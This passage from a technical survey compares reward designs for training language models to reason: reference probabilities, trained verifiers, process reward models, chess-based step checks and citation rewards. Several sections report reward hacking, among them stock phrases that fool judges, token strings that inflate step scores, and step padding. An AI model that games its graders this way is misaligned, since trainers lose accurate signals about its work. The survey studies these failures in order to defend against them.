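| Training | Perplexity of reference proofs | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.77 | 5 |

The probability reward was too close to zero for the policy to learn from it. The other rewards made the references more probable, but the policy stopped reasoning, and some of the few tokens that remained were formatting. The policy had learned to write the reference directly, as in supervised fine-tuning.

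Kwiatkowski and colleagues trace the start of this shortening to the untrained model, in which shorter reasoning was correlated with a higher log-probability of the reference. Penalizing short reasoning or strengthening the KL penalty preserved the reasoning but worsened the results. They consider the question open because Tang and colleagues, who trained about ten times longer and with larger batches, did beat supervised fine-tuning.

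### Comparing answers with a trained verifier

A trainer can also let the policy write an answer and use another model to judge whether that answer matches the reference. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that works across subjects. They collected 160,000 responses from a policy during training, had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mark each one against its reference, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on those judgments. The reward is either the verifier's yes-or-no judgment or the probability it assigns to "yes".

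Their data came from school mathematics questions, whose reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, and college exam questions in at least 48 subjects. The table shows the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter policy trained with one of the three algorithms they tried.

| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule-based matching | 57.2 | 24.2 |
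| 72B judge, yes or no | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| 7B verifier, yes or no | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| 7B verifier, probability of "yes" | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The small verifier did as well as the large judge that had labelled its training data. Using probabilities helped on college subjects here, but with another algorithm it made almost no difference to the small verifier's results (29.0 against 29.1).

The gap between the verifier and the rule widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. Accuracy on college subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule only looked for the reference text inside the answer, so a better rule might have kept working with more data. In the version published in 2026, Su and colleagues report that their policy beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by 8.6% and that the gains carried over to seven other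 benchmarks.

The policy's answer can fool a verifier that reads it, a risk that a fixed reference avoids. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time on average. In a training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Su and colleagues' verifier was trained on verdicts from a Qwen2.5-72B model, so it may have the same weakness.

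Even an honest comparison with a reference answer can be ambiguous, because the question may not specify whether a rounded number or a partial list is acceptable. *AutoVerifier* (2026) learns these unstated conventions from a verifier's recurring errors and outperformed earlier reference-based verifiers on four benchmarks.

### Scoring a response with a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a related reward that needs no reference answer. They score the policy's response by its cross-model entropy, which is the average negative log-probability per token under a second, frozen model. Responses with lower cross-model entropy receive a higher reward.

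For a whole response *y*, policy π_θ and second model π_φ, the expected log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\phi(y)\bigr] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

*H* is the policy's entropy. Maximizing the left side pulls the policy toward the second model and makes the policy's responses less varied. Without a drift penalty, the optimal policy would always give the second model's most probable response, whether or not it was correct.

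Gorbett and Shirazi trained six small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on general instructions. Two language-model judges then compared responses to 805 prompts. Each trained model beat its starting version, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%, counting ties as half a win. A trained OLMo model used no preference data but came close to a version that its developers had trained on such data, winning 44.0% of comparisons against it.

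They also varied the second model while training the same small Qwen model:

| Second model | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| A copy of the same Qwen model | 63.0% |
| A larger model from the Gemma family | 70.0% |

A copy of the policy shares its mistakes, but a model from another family was trained differently and may not share them. The Gemma model was also about eight times larger than the policy, so size could explain part of its advantage. However, a Qwen model three times larger than the policy brought no extra gain. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see the policy collapse into imitating the second model's style, but they did not test long training runs.

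### Correct answers in other words

VeriFree is equivalent to an exact-match check only if the answer has one correct wording. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After one line of reasoning, the policy answers "1.6" with probability 0.6 and "8/5" with probability 0.3, so it is right 90% of the time. After another, it answers "8/5" with probability 0.5 and is otherwise wrong. The rewards are 0.3 and 0.5, so training favours the second line of reasoning, even though it leads to a correct answer less often.

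Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by adding equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, which improved results only slightly. However, short mathematical answers have few equivalent forms, while an explanation has too many to list. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that summing the probabilities of all acceptable answers would take too much computation, and they recommend ordinary RLVR wherever a good checker exists.

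*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead has the policy write its own answer first, then bases the reward on how probable the reference becomes after that answer. After writing "1.6", the policy should assign a high probability to "8/5", so the paraphrase earns credit. The reward still comes from the policy's own probabilities, so a wrong answer will also earn credit if the policy treats it as equivalent to the reference.

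### Unchecked reasoning and unreliable graders

None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning is valid. Su and colleagues give their verifier only the last step of a response. A probability reward depends on the reasoning only through its effect on the reference's probability. RLPR's subtraction removes credit for references that the policy could have guessed without reasoning, but reasoning that happens to hint at the reference still earns a reward.

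The measured gains also depend on how the answers are graded. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on mixed problems, adding a judge to the checker raised measured accuracy by about 25% and changed which method was ahead. Su and colleagues graded their final results with the same 72-billion-parameter model that had labelled the verifier's training data. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but two models can make the same mistakes, and a policy trained on one model's verdicts may learn to produce answers that this model in particular accepts.

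Differences between test procedures can be larger than the differences between rewards. Zhou and colleagues measured General-Reasoner-7B, a model trained with a separate verifier, at 58.7% on MMLU-Pro. Yu and colleagues measured it at 55.4%, using a sample of 1,000 questions and different generation settings. The two measurements differ by 3.3 points, while RLPR's lead over General-Reasoner-7B in the second test was 0.6 points.

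## Experiments on checking reasoning steps

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lucky guess, a correct answer from a faulty derivation. A model that needs the area of a circle of radius 2 may use the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and still get the correct answer, 4π. An outcome reward then reinforces the wrong formula along with the right answer.

For the PRIME benchmark, experts marked model solutions to university-level science and engineering problems and found lucky guesses in 16.98% of the solutions. This figure appears to cover the finished benchmark, which kept only solutions that an automatic verifier had judged inconsistently over eight attempts, so the rate among ordinary solutions is probably lower.

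Step checks are also attractive where no answer key exists, because a trainer may be able to verify parts of an argument whose conclusion nobody can check. So far, researchers have mostly tested step checks on tasks with known answers.

### Outcome rewards and the reasoning they produce

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of written reasoning before and after ordinary RLVR. The first, causal importance, is how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after *k* of its *T* tokens, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its eventual answer at that point, *p*_k, with the probability after the full reasoning, *p*_T:

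$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the answer's probability is 0.9 from the first token to the last, the score is zero because the reasoning did not change the probability. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

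The second property, sufficiency, is whether an outside reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

After RLVR on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic problems, the causal importance of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

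Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model scored about 5 points higher on average when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer immediately than when they trained it with reasoning. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points higher when trained with reasoning. Low values on the two measures therefore do not always reflect a loss of ability, but they do mean that a reader cannot use the reasoning to check the answer.

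Two remedies worked. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model before starting RLVR. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 during RLVR, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy also ended higher. The second remedy was to add either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which generally raised both measures without reducing accuracy. The model could have increased its sufficiency reward just by restating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement remained after the researchers removed such restatements.

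Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct. A model can rely on a clear but wrong argument, so a trainer who wants sound reasoning needs labels for the steps.

### Where step labels come from

Human annotators produced the earliest labels by marking steps in solutions as right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 trained process reward models on such labels. Human labeling is expensive and still leaves mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, are wrong.

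Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, replaced the annotators with sampling. A model completes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule that counts a step as good if the share of successful completions reaches a threshold.

Suppose seven tickets cost 6 euros each, with 5 euros off the total, so the correct answer is 37. A model writes eight completions after each of three possible first steps, and the threshold is one half.

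| First step | Completions that reach 37 | Label | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 8 of 8 | good | yes |
| 7 × 6 = 48 | 5 of 8 | good | no |
| This costs the same as 6 tickets at 7 euros each | 3 of 8 | bad | yes |

The second step is wrong, but five completions correct the mistake, so it gets a good label. The third is true but unusual, and most completions go wrong after it. The labels therefore measure how likely this particular model is to recover or to continue well, and a model that is better at correcting itself will give good labels to more wrong steps. The method also needs an answer key, so it cannot label steps in problems whose answers nobody knows.

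A deterministic check compares a stated claim with a rule or a recorded fact. For example, checking with a calculator shows that "7 × 6 = 48" is wrong, whatever the model writes next. The difficulty is getting the model to state its reasoning as claims that a program can find and check.

### Verifiable Process Supervision

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, addressed that difficulty with Verifiable Process Supervision (VPS), which they tested mainly on chess. They took 10,000 positions that the chess engine Stockfish had analysed and generated a written analysis of the three best moves in each, using a fixed format. For each move, the text covers any capture, check or forced mate, a likely continuation, the resulting advantage in pawns and the player's chance of winning. It ends by naming the best move. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts taught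 the model the format.

During reinforcement learning, a program finds the claims by matching patterns in the text and scores each type of claim from 0 to 1, giving 0 if the claim is missing. It verifies captures and checks using the rules of chess, and winning chances and continuations using Stockfish's values as the correct answers. It also tests whether the model's final choice is the move to which the model gave the best chance of winning.

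Numerical claims can earn partial credit. If a claim is off by *d*, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le \delta \\ 1 - \dfrac{d-\delta}{\Delta-\delta} & \delta < d \le \Delta \\ 0 & d > \Delta \end{cases}$$

For winning chances, δ is 0.1 percentage points and Δ is 10. If Stockfish gives a move an 87% chance and the model outputs 83%, the error is 4 points and the reward is 1 − 3.9/9.9, or about 0.61.

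The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda\sum_k w_k r_k$$

*R*_move is a separate neural network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, and λ is 1. The weights *w*_k add up to 1 and shift toward the types of claim that the model gets wrong most often. If μ_k is the recent average of *r*_k, then *w*_k is proportional to exp((1 − μ_k)/*T*), subject to a minimum. With *T* = 0.5, a type of claim with an average of 0.1 gets about five times the weight of one with an average of 0.9. In one run, the model soon learned to recognize checks, and their weight fell to the minimum of 0.05. The weight on predicting continuations, the hardest part, rose to 0.24.

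The table compares VPS with fine-tuning alone and with fine-tuning followed by GRPO on the quality of the move.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in winning chances | Choice matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO on the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
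| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GRPO on the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

VPS hardly changed how often the models found the best move, but it made their analysis much more accurate. After ordinary GRPO, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Some of the large errors in winning chances may be missing estimates, which count as errors of 100 points.

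VPS directly rewards these properties, so their improvement is unsurprising. As a more independent test, Kim and colleagues had three language models rate the reasoning from 1 to 5, comparing VPS with GRPO at equal accuracy. This time, the GRPO models had not learned the structured format. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 with VPS and 2.58 with GRPO. Its largest gain was in clarity and its smallest was in relevance, which covers whether the analysis considers sensible moves. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect the tidier format.

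Using a language model's judgments as the reward worked less well. When GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning during training, the policy began to think out loud, a style the judge may have mistaken for careful analysis. GPT-4o rated this policy's reasoning 2.25 on average, compared with 3.42 for VPS. Scoring with GPT-4o-mini also added about 25% to training time, while VPS added about 3% because the researchers had run Stockfish on all the positions in advance.

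A small Qwen model showed the same pattern on school word problems. Training with VPS and ordinary GRPO gave almost the same accuracy, 76.3% and 76.0%, but 90.5% of the arithmetic in the VPS model's reasoning was correct, compared with 65.8% for the GRPO model.

### What a domain must supply

VPS works only if the trainer knows in advance which claims a good analysis should contain and has an easy, reliable way to check each of them. Chess players have developed such a list over centuries, and the claims can be checked using the rules and a strong engine. The claims must also matter to the conclusion, since a policy could describe every capture correctly and still misjudge the position. A legal argument or a proposed disease mechanism has no standard list of claims, and its decisive step may be a judgment that no rule or database can settle.

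Existing records can sometimes take the place of an engine. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOVERA*, generated questions about videos from datasets that already recorded the time of each action, the positions of objects and the path of the camera. Fixed rules computed both the answer and the steps leading to it from the same records. A response with *N* steps then earns a process reward of

$$R_p = \frac{2K}{N+M}$$

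where *M* is the number of reference steps and *K* is the greatest number that the response matches in the right order. A response with four steps, three of which match a five-step reference, earns 6/9, or about 0.67.

An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 39.9% of the test questions correctly before training, 52.3% after training that rewarded only answers, and 55.8% after training that also rewarded reasoning steps. The share of responses with both a correct answer and a perfect set of steps rose from 9.3% to 22.2% with answer rewards alone and to 22.9% with step rewards added. Most of the gain on this second measure therefore came without step rewards, although both trained versions had first learned the format from worked examples. Results on other video tests were mixed. Step rewards raised the score on one from 41.1% to 43.0% but lowered it on another from 38.5% to 35.8%. Ma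 and colleagues caution that their verifier checks the reasoning the model writes, which may not be how it reached the answer.

### Rewarding sound derivations

When no program can check the steps, a language model can judge the derivation as a whole. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen base models on problems from many subjects, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the verifier. They compared a reward that required only a correct answer with one that also required the verifier to find the derivation sound. Adding the derivation check raised average accuracy across seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 37.1% to 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

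The gains were largest on competition mathematics, where the smaller model improved from 21.0% to 29.6% on AIME 2024. But on SuperGPQA, a test covering many graduate subjects, the larger model's score fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. All seven tests score only final answers, so they do not show whether lucky guesses became rarer.

The verifier was unreliable at catching lucky guesses, the task that motivated the experiment. It caught only 45.9% of those in the PRIME benchmark, although they are unusually hard cases. Four verifiers specialized in comparing answers caught between 4.7% and 11.9%. Among five verifiers that the researchers tried as rewards, those with higher overall accuracy on the benchmark generally produced better policies. With only five verifiers, general ability could explain much of this pattern, because the larger general-purpose models scored higher on the benchmark and also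 produced better policies.

Scientific problems often require tools, such as a program that compares protein sequences, and running the tool to check a step can take minutes. Zhao and colleagues trained a process reward model, Sci-PRM, to judge such steps without running anything. Their training data contained about 86,000 steps from biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. They marked a tool step as bad if the call failed. For the remaining steps, they used completions together with a language model that judged whether the solution had chosen the right tool, called it correctly and interpreted the result correctly.

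On steps that used molecular tools, a general model that could run the code judged 86% correctly but took 283 seconds on average. Sci-PRM judged 76% correctly in 0.76 seconds. The researchers then used it as a reward for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | BioProBench (laboratory protocols) | ChemBench (chemistry) | Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 60.1 | 37.5 |
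| Learned outcome reward | 68.7 | 65.2 | 40.2 |
| Sci-PRM | 69.6 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

The large gain on Mol-Instructions should be treated with some caution because Sci-PRM's training data included problems from the same collection, although not from its test portion. On BioProBench, the advantage was less than one point. The experiment also compared Sci-PRM with a learned model that predicts whether the final answer is right, so it does not establish that step scores beat an answer key.

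### How policies exploit learned step scores

Learned step scores can rise without the reasoning improving. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) put two families of process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, through increasingly severe tests. Rewording a solution without changing its meaning rarely moved either family's score by more than 0.1. Results for logical errors were less consistent. When the researchers attached a solution to an unrelated question, the Skywork model's score usually fell sharply, but the Qwen model's score often stayed high.

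They next searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. Adding a hundred tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus" and formatting marks, raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string also worked on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork model was more resistant to this attack, and the same kind of attack lowered the Qwen model's average score.

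That resistance did not carry over to reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on AIME problems with step scores as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A policy this small would solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the result is better evidence of a problem with the scores than of lost ability. Training against Skywork produced elaborate but flawed arguments, while training against Qwen produced responses so short that they had almost no content to get wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. Style therefore strongly affected the scores of the trained policy's responses, though it had hardly affected those of ordinary solutions.

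How a trainer combines the step scores affects which tricks work. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show what happens when a policy pads a solution with extra steps. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r̄*, adding *m* steps with an average of *ū* changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r)$$

A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with the mistake in the last step, has an average score of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.1. Adding three steps that each score 0.95, perhaps presented as double-checks of the result, raises the average to 0.775. The minimum stays at 0.1 because adding steps can never raise it.

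They confirmed this on the Qwen process reward model by editing correct solutions to school word problems so that the answers became wrong. When they averaged the step scores, padding raised the overall score of 44 of these solutions, by up to 0.294, but it raised only one when they took the minimum. But a policy can still raise the minimum by removing or rewriting its weakest step. The short responses in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment may have earned high scores this way, since the researchers used the minimum with the Qwen model.

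Shihab and Afrin also fine-tuned the process reward model on the edits that had fooled it. A new search for such edits succeeded 3.7% to 7.4% of the time, down from 14.8%, and the model still ranked ordinary solutions well. These searches edited existing solutions, which is a weaker test of the scores than training a policy against them. Repairing most known weaknesses also doesn't guarantee that the rest are minor. In a simulation with 576 types of attack, repairing 96% of them left one that was still 62% as severe as the original worst case.

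### Using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the damage by scoring steps with a process reward model only when every rollout for a question fails, because GRPO would then learn nothing from the answers. If some rollouts are right and others wrong, the method is ordinary GRPO with an answer key. Complete failure is common on hard problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters still earned no reward on 39.9% of its training problems after a full pass through them.

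Like the process supervision in DeepSeekMath, VeriGate credits each step *j* of a failed rollout *i* with the scores *r* from that step to the last one, *S*_i. But it normalizes these sums, over all steps of all rollouts for the question, instead of the individual scores:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Suppose two failed rollouts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. Summing the scores from each step onward gives 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 for the first rollout and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 for the second. The resulting advantages are about +1.7, +0.3, −1.0 and +0.7, −0.7, −1.0. The two first steps have equal scores, but the one followed by a higher-scoring second step gets a larger advantage.

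As in ordinary GRPO, normalization cancels the effect of any habit that raises all the sums for a question equally. But each extra step with a positive score raises the sums for earlier steps in that rollout only, so the formula could still reward padding a solution to make it longer.

The next table gives the small model's accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
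|---|---|
| Answer key only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Answer key, with the product of step scores when every rollout fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

This model's accuracy on school word problems collapsed when step scores replaced the answer key: it was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% when the model trained with the key. The same replacement lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only about one point on average. Restricting step scores to failed groups prevented the collapse even with the simple product, so the restriction mattered more than VeriGate's formula.

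Agrawal and colleagues describe the improvement over the answer key as about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the averages rose by 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the small model's gain came from one test, AMC.

A second process reward model, not used in training, also scored the policies on a set of hard problems. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the model used in its training but only 0.03 under the second model. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, which suggests that it had learned fewer of one scorer's quirks. Both policies solved under 2% of these problems, so the better step scores did not come with more correct answers. The restriction depends on an answer key, because without one a trainer cannot tell when every rollout has failed.

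## Experiments on checking claims against evidence

Fixed rules let a program check a sum or a chess move, but they can verify few statements in medicine or history. Many of these statements are based on documents, so a trainer can reward a policy for making claims that its sources support. This check doesn't need an answer key for the claims, although most experiments so far also used one for the final answer.

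### From a text to a score

*DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training models to write research reports, computes such a reward claim by claim. A language model splits the report into claims, and a program collects the passages cited for each one. A judge then decides whether those passages support the claim fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. The method combines this score with a citation precision score and adds a reward for citations that point to passages the model retrieved.

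An answer can cite accurately without citing thoroughly. In an example from *DeepTRACE* (2025), an answer has seven citations, four of which support their statements, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. But there are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A policy rewarded for accuracy alone could score well by citing sources only for its safest statements.

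Citations are often a small part of the total reward. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives citations a weight of 0.2, a rubric 0.5, format 0.2 and use of the search tool 0.1. A report that gets no credit for citations could therefore still score up to 0.8.

### Support, truth and completeness

The checks described above measure whether a source supports a claim, meaning that it contains the same claim. They do not measure whether the claim is true, which also requires the source to be right, or whether the evidence is complete, which requires the writer to have looked for opposing findings too.

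Checking that a cited paper exists does not show that it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents and found that only 0.7% of the identifiers were made up, but 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claims attached to them. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full texts. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar gap in 14 models. The models' links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was their weakest point, and it fell as they searched more.

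### Overlap with known evidence

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models to search a collection of documents and decide whether it supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information. Annotators had already chosen the relevant passages for each claim, called the gold evidence. If *P* is the set of passages the model selects and *G* is the gold set, the evidence reward is

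$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

and the total is

$$R = w\,R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct format earns 1 point, and a correct verdict earns 2 points multiplied by a weight *w*, which discourages lucky guesses. The weight is 1 if the model finds all the gold passages, 0.5 if it finds more than half, and 0 otherwise. The overlap between the selected and gold passages adds up to 1 more point. If there are three gold passages and the model selects two of them plus an irrelevant one, the overlap is 2/4 and *w* is 0.5, so a correct verdict in the right format earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points out of 4. The same verdict without any evidence would earn only the format point.

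Training raised the share of claims for which a three-billion-parameter Qwen model got both the verdict and the evidence right. The share rose from 19.0% to 49.1% on FEVER, a set of short factual claims, and from 22.8% to 38.8% on SciFact, whose claims come from research papers. More than half of the SciFact gain came from claims with too little information to judge, for which *w* is always 1 and the test did not require the full evidence. The model's score on those claims rose from 63.7% to 90.3%, but it reached only 11.4% on supported claims and 14.8% on refuted ones.

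He and colleagues found that refuted claims were generally the hardest, probably because the model has to find specific evidence against them. On FEVEROUS, another test set, the trained model succeeded on 30.3% of supported claims but only 11.2% of refuted ones. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since the researchers had removed the roughly 30% of claims that GPT-4o got wrong even when given the evidence. The method also requires annotators to find the right passages first.

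### Scoring the parts separately

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check claims against a source and explain its verdict. Its output includes matched quotations, reasoning steps, a verdict, a confidence level and a diagnosis of any error. They argue that a single pass-or-fail reward gives almost no signal for such output.

The argument is sound when a pass requires every part to be right. If five independent parts are each right half the time, one response in 32 passes, and 78% of groups of eight responses contain no pass. GRPO learns nothing from those groups, while scoring the parts separately would still distinguish better responses from worse.

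Yuan and colleagues used a reward with weights of 0.30 each for quotations and reasoning, 0.15 each for the verdict and diagnosis, and 0.10 for format, with a small adjustment for confidence. The model's F1 score, which balances precision and recall, rose from 64.9 to 69.0 on ClearFacts, a fact-checking benchmark. With a pass-or-fail reward for the verdict, the score stayed below 65.

However, their explanation of that failure does not fit how GRPO calculates advantages. They report that about 40% of responses passed, but that advantages stayed within ±0.15 and then shrank. In any group of eight with both passes and failures, every advantage has a magnitude of at least about 0.38. The pass-or-fail run may therefore have failed for another reason.

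The separate scores also measure less than their names suggest. The quotation score checks that the model has filled in the fields, chosen a valid status and kept to a reasonable length, but it never compares the quotation with the source, so an invented quotation can get full marks. The average quotation score rose from 0.917 to 0.997, which shows that the model learned to meet these requirements but doesn't show that its quotations became more accurate.

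### FaithMed

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied step-by-step evidence checks to medical exam questions. Its model can search medical literature several times before answering. The reward follows the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. Working with clinicians, the researchers wrote 26 criteria, then merged, rewrote or removed those that overlapped, rarely applied or almost always gave the same result. This left 15 yes-or-no criteria, three for each stage. The table shows how often a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses met them.

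| Stage | What the judge looks for | Steps scored | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A clear, specific clinical question | First step | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Acquire | A search aimed at a particular gap in knowledge | Searches | 30.2% | 53.9% |
| Appraise | Accurate use of the passages, noting conflicts and gaps | Steps after a search | 26.1% | 48.5% |
| Apply | Whether the evidence fits this patient and rules out other answers | Steps after a search | 23.3% | 41.4% |
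| Assess | Uncertainty, reconsidered first guesses and trade-offs | Final answer | 9.0% | 19.1% |

A step is easier to get right after a good search than after a bad one. FaithMed therefore compares each step only with steps for the same question that followed similar retrieved evidence. Within each group, it subtracts the average result for each criterion, averages the differences for each step, and normalizes the resulting scores as GRPO does.

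Suppose three steps follow the same passages about a drug. The first describes the passages accurately and checks that they apply to the patient, the second is accurate but skips the check, and the third does neither. Two-thirds of the steps are accurate and one-third include the check, so the first step scores (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0.5, the second 0 and the third −0.5. After normalization, their process advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

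The full advantage of step *k* in rollout *i* is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.05\,A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}$$

In this example, the process term adds or subtracts only about 0.06, so the final answer usually dominates. But if the rollouts for a question are all correct or all wrong, only the process term remains.

Average accuracy on seven medical tests was as follows:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
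|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and one process score per rollout | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| FaithMed | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring each step separately mattered, since a single process score for the whole rollout barely helped. The gains were uneven. More than half of the larger model's improvement over answer-only training came from one test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On a test of health knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. When the models first learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, step scores added only 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

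### Verifiers that look things up

A model that judges medical statements from memory may approve a false one because it sounds familiar. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, Med-TIV, to search PubMed abstracts and textbooks before deciding whether a solution contains an error. They tested it by having a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model generate up to 32 solutions per question, discarding those the verifier rejected, and taking a majority vote among the rest.

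On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, this method reached 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for a plain majority vote. An earlier verifier that retrieves documents only once reached 70.0%, and one that relies on memory reached 64.9%. These verifiers also differed in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the value of searching. With the same training method, adding search raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 70.5% with one model writing the solutions and from 76.1% to 77.1% with another. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the verifier. The researchers used the verifier only to select finished answers, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against it would learn to exploit its errors.

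In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well verifiers judge individual steps of medical reasoning. They planted 14 kinds of error in correct solutions, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one example, the solution includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis.

The benchmark's main score averages F1 for wrong steps and F1 for right ones. The best of 20 general and medical models prompted to act as judges, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. A Qwen model with eight billion parameters reached 86.6% after training on similar examples. Error rates on the flawed solutions show how differently verifiers can fail:

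| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.9% | 85.7% | 0.02 |
| Meditron3-8B | 96.4% | 9.7% | 0.06 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 75.7% | 0.71 |

QwQ rejects almost everything and Meditron accepts almost everything, so neither would be much use as a reward. Even the trained model caught only 53.4% of missing prerequisites and 68.8% of missing safety checks, compared with 97.5% of wrong numbers. Skill at checking mathematics did not transfer well either, as the best process reward model trained on mathematics caught 31.7% of the wrong steps. The researchers planted the errors, so performance on naturally occurring mistakes could differ.

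### Citation rewards for research agents

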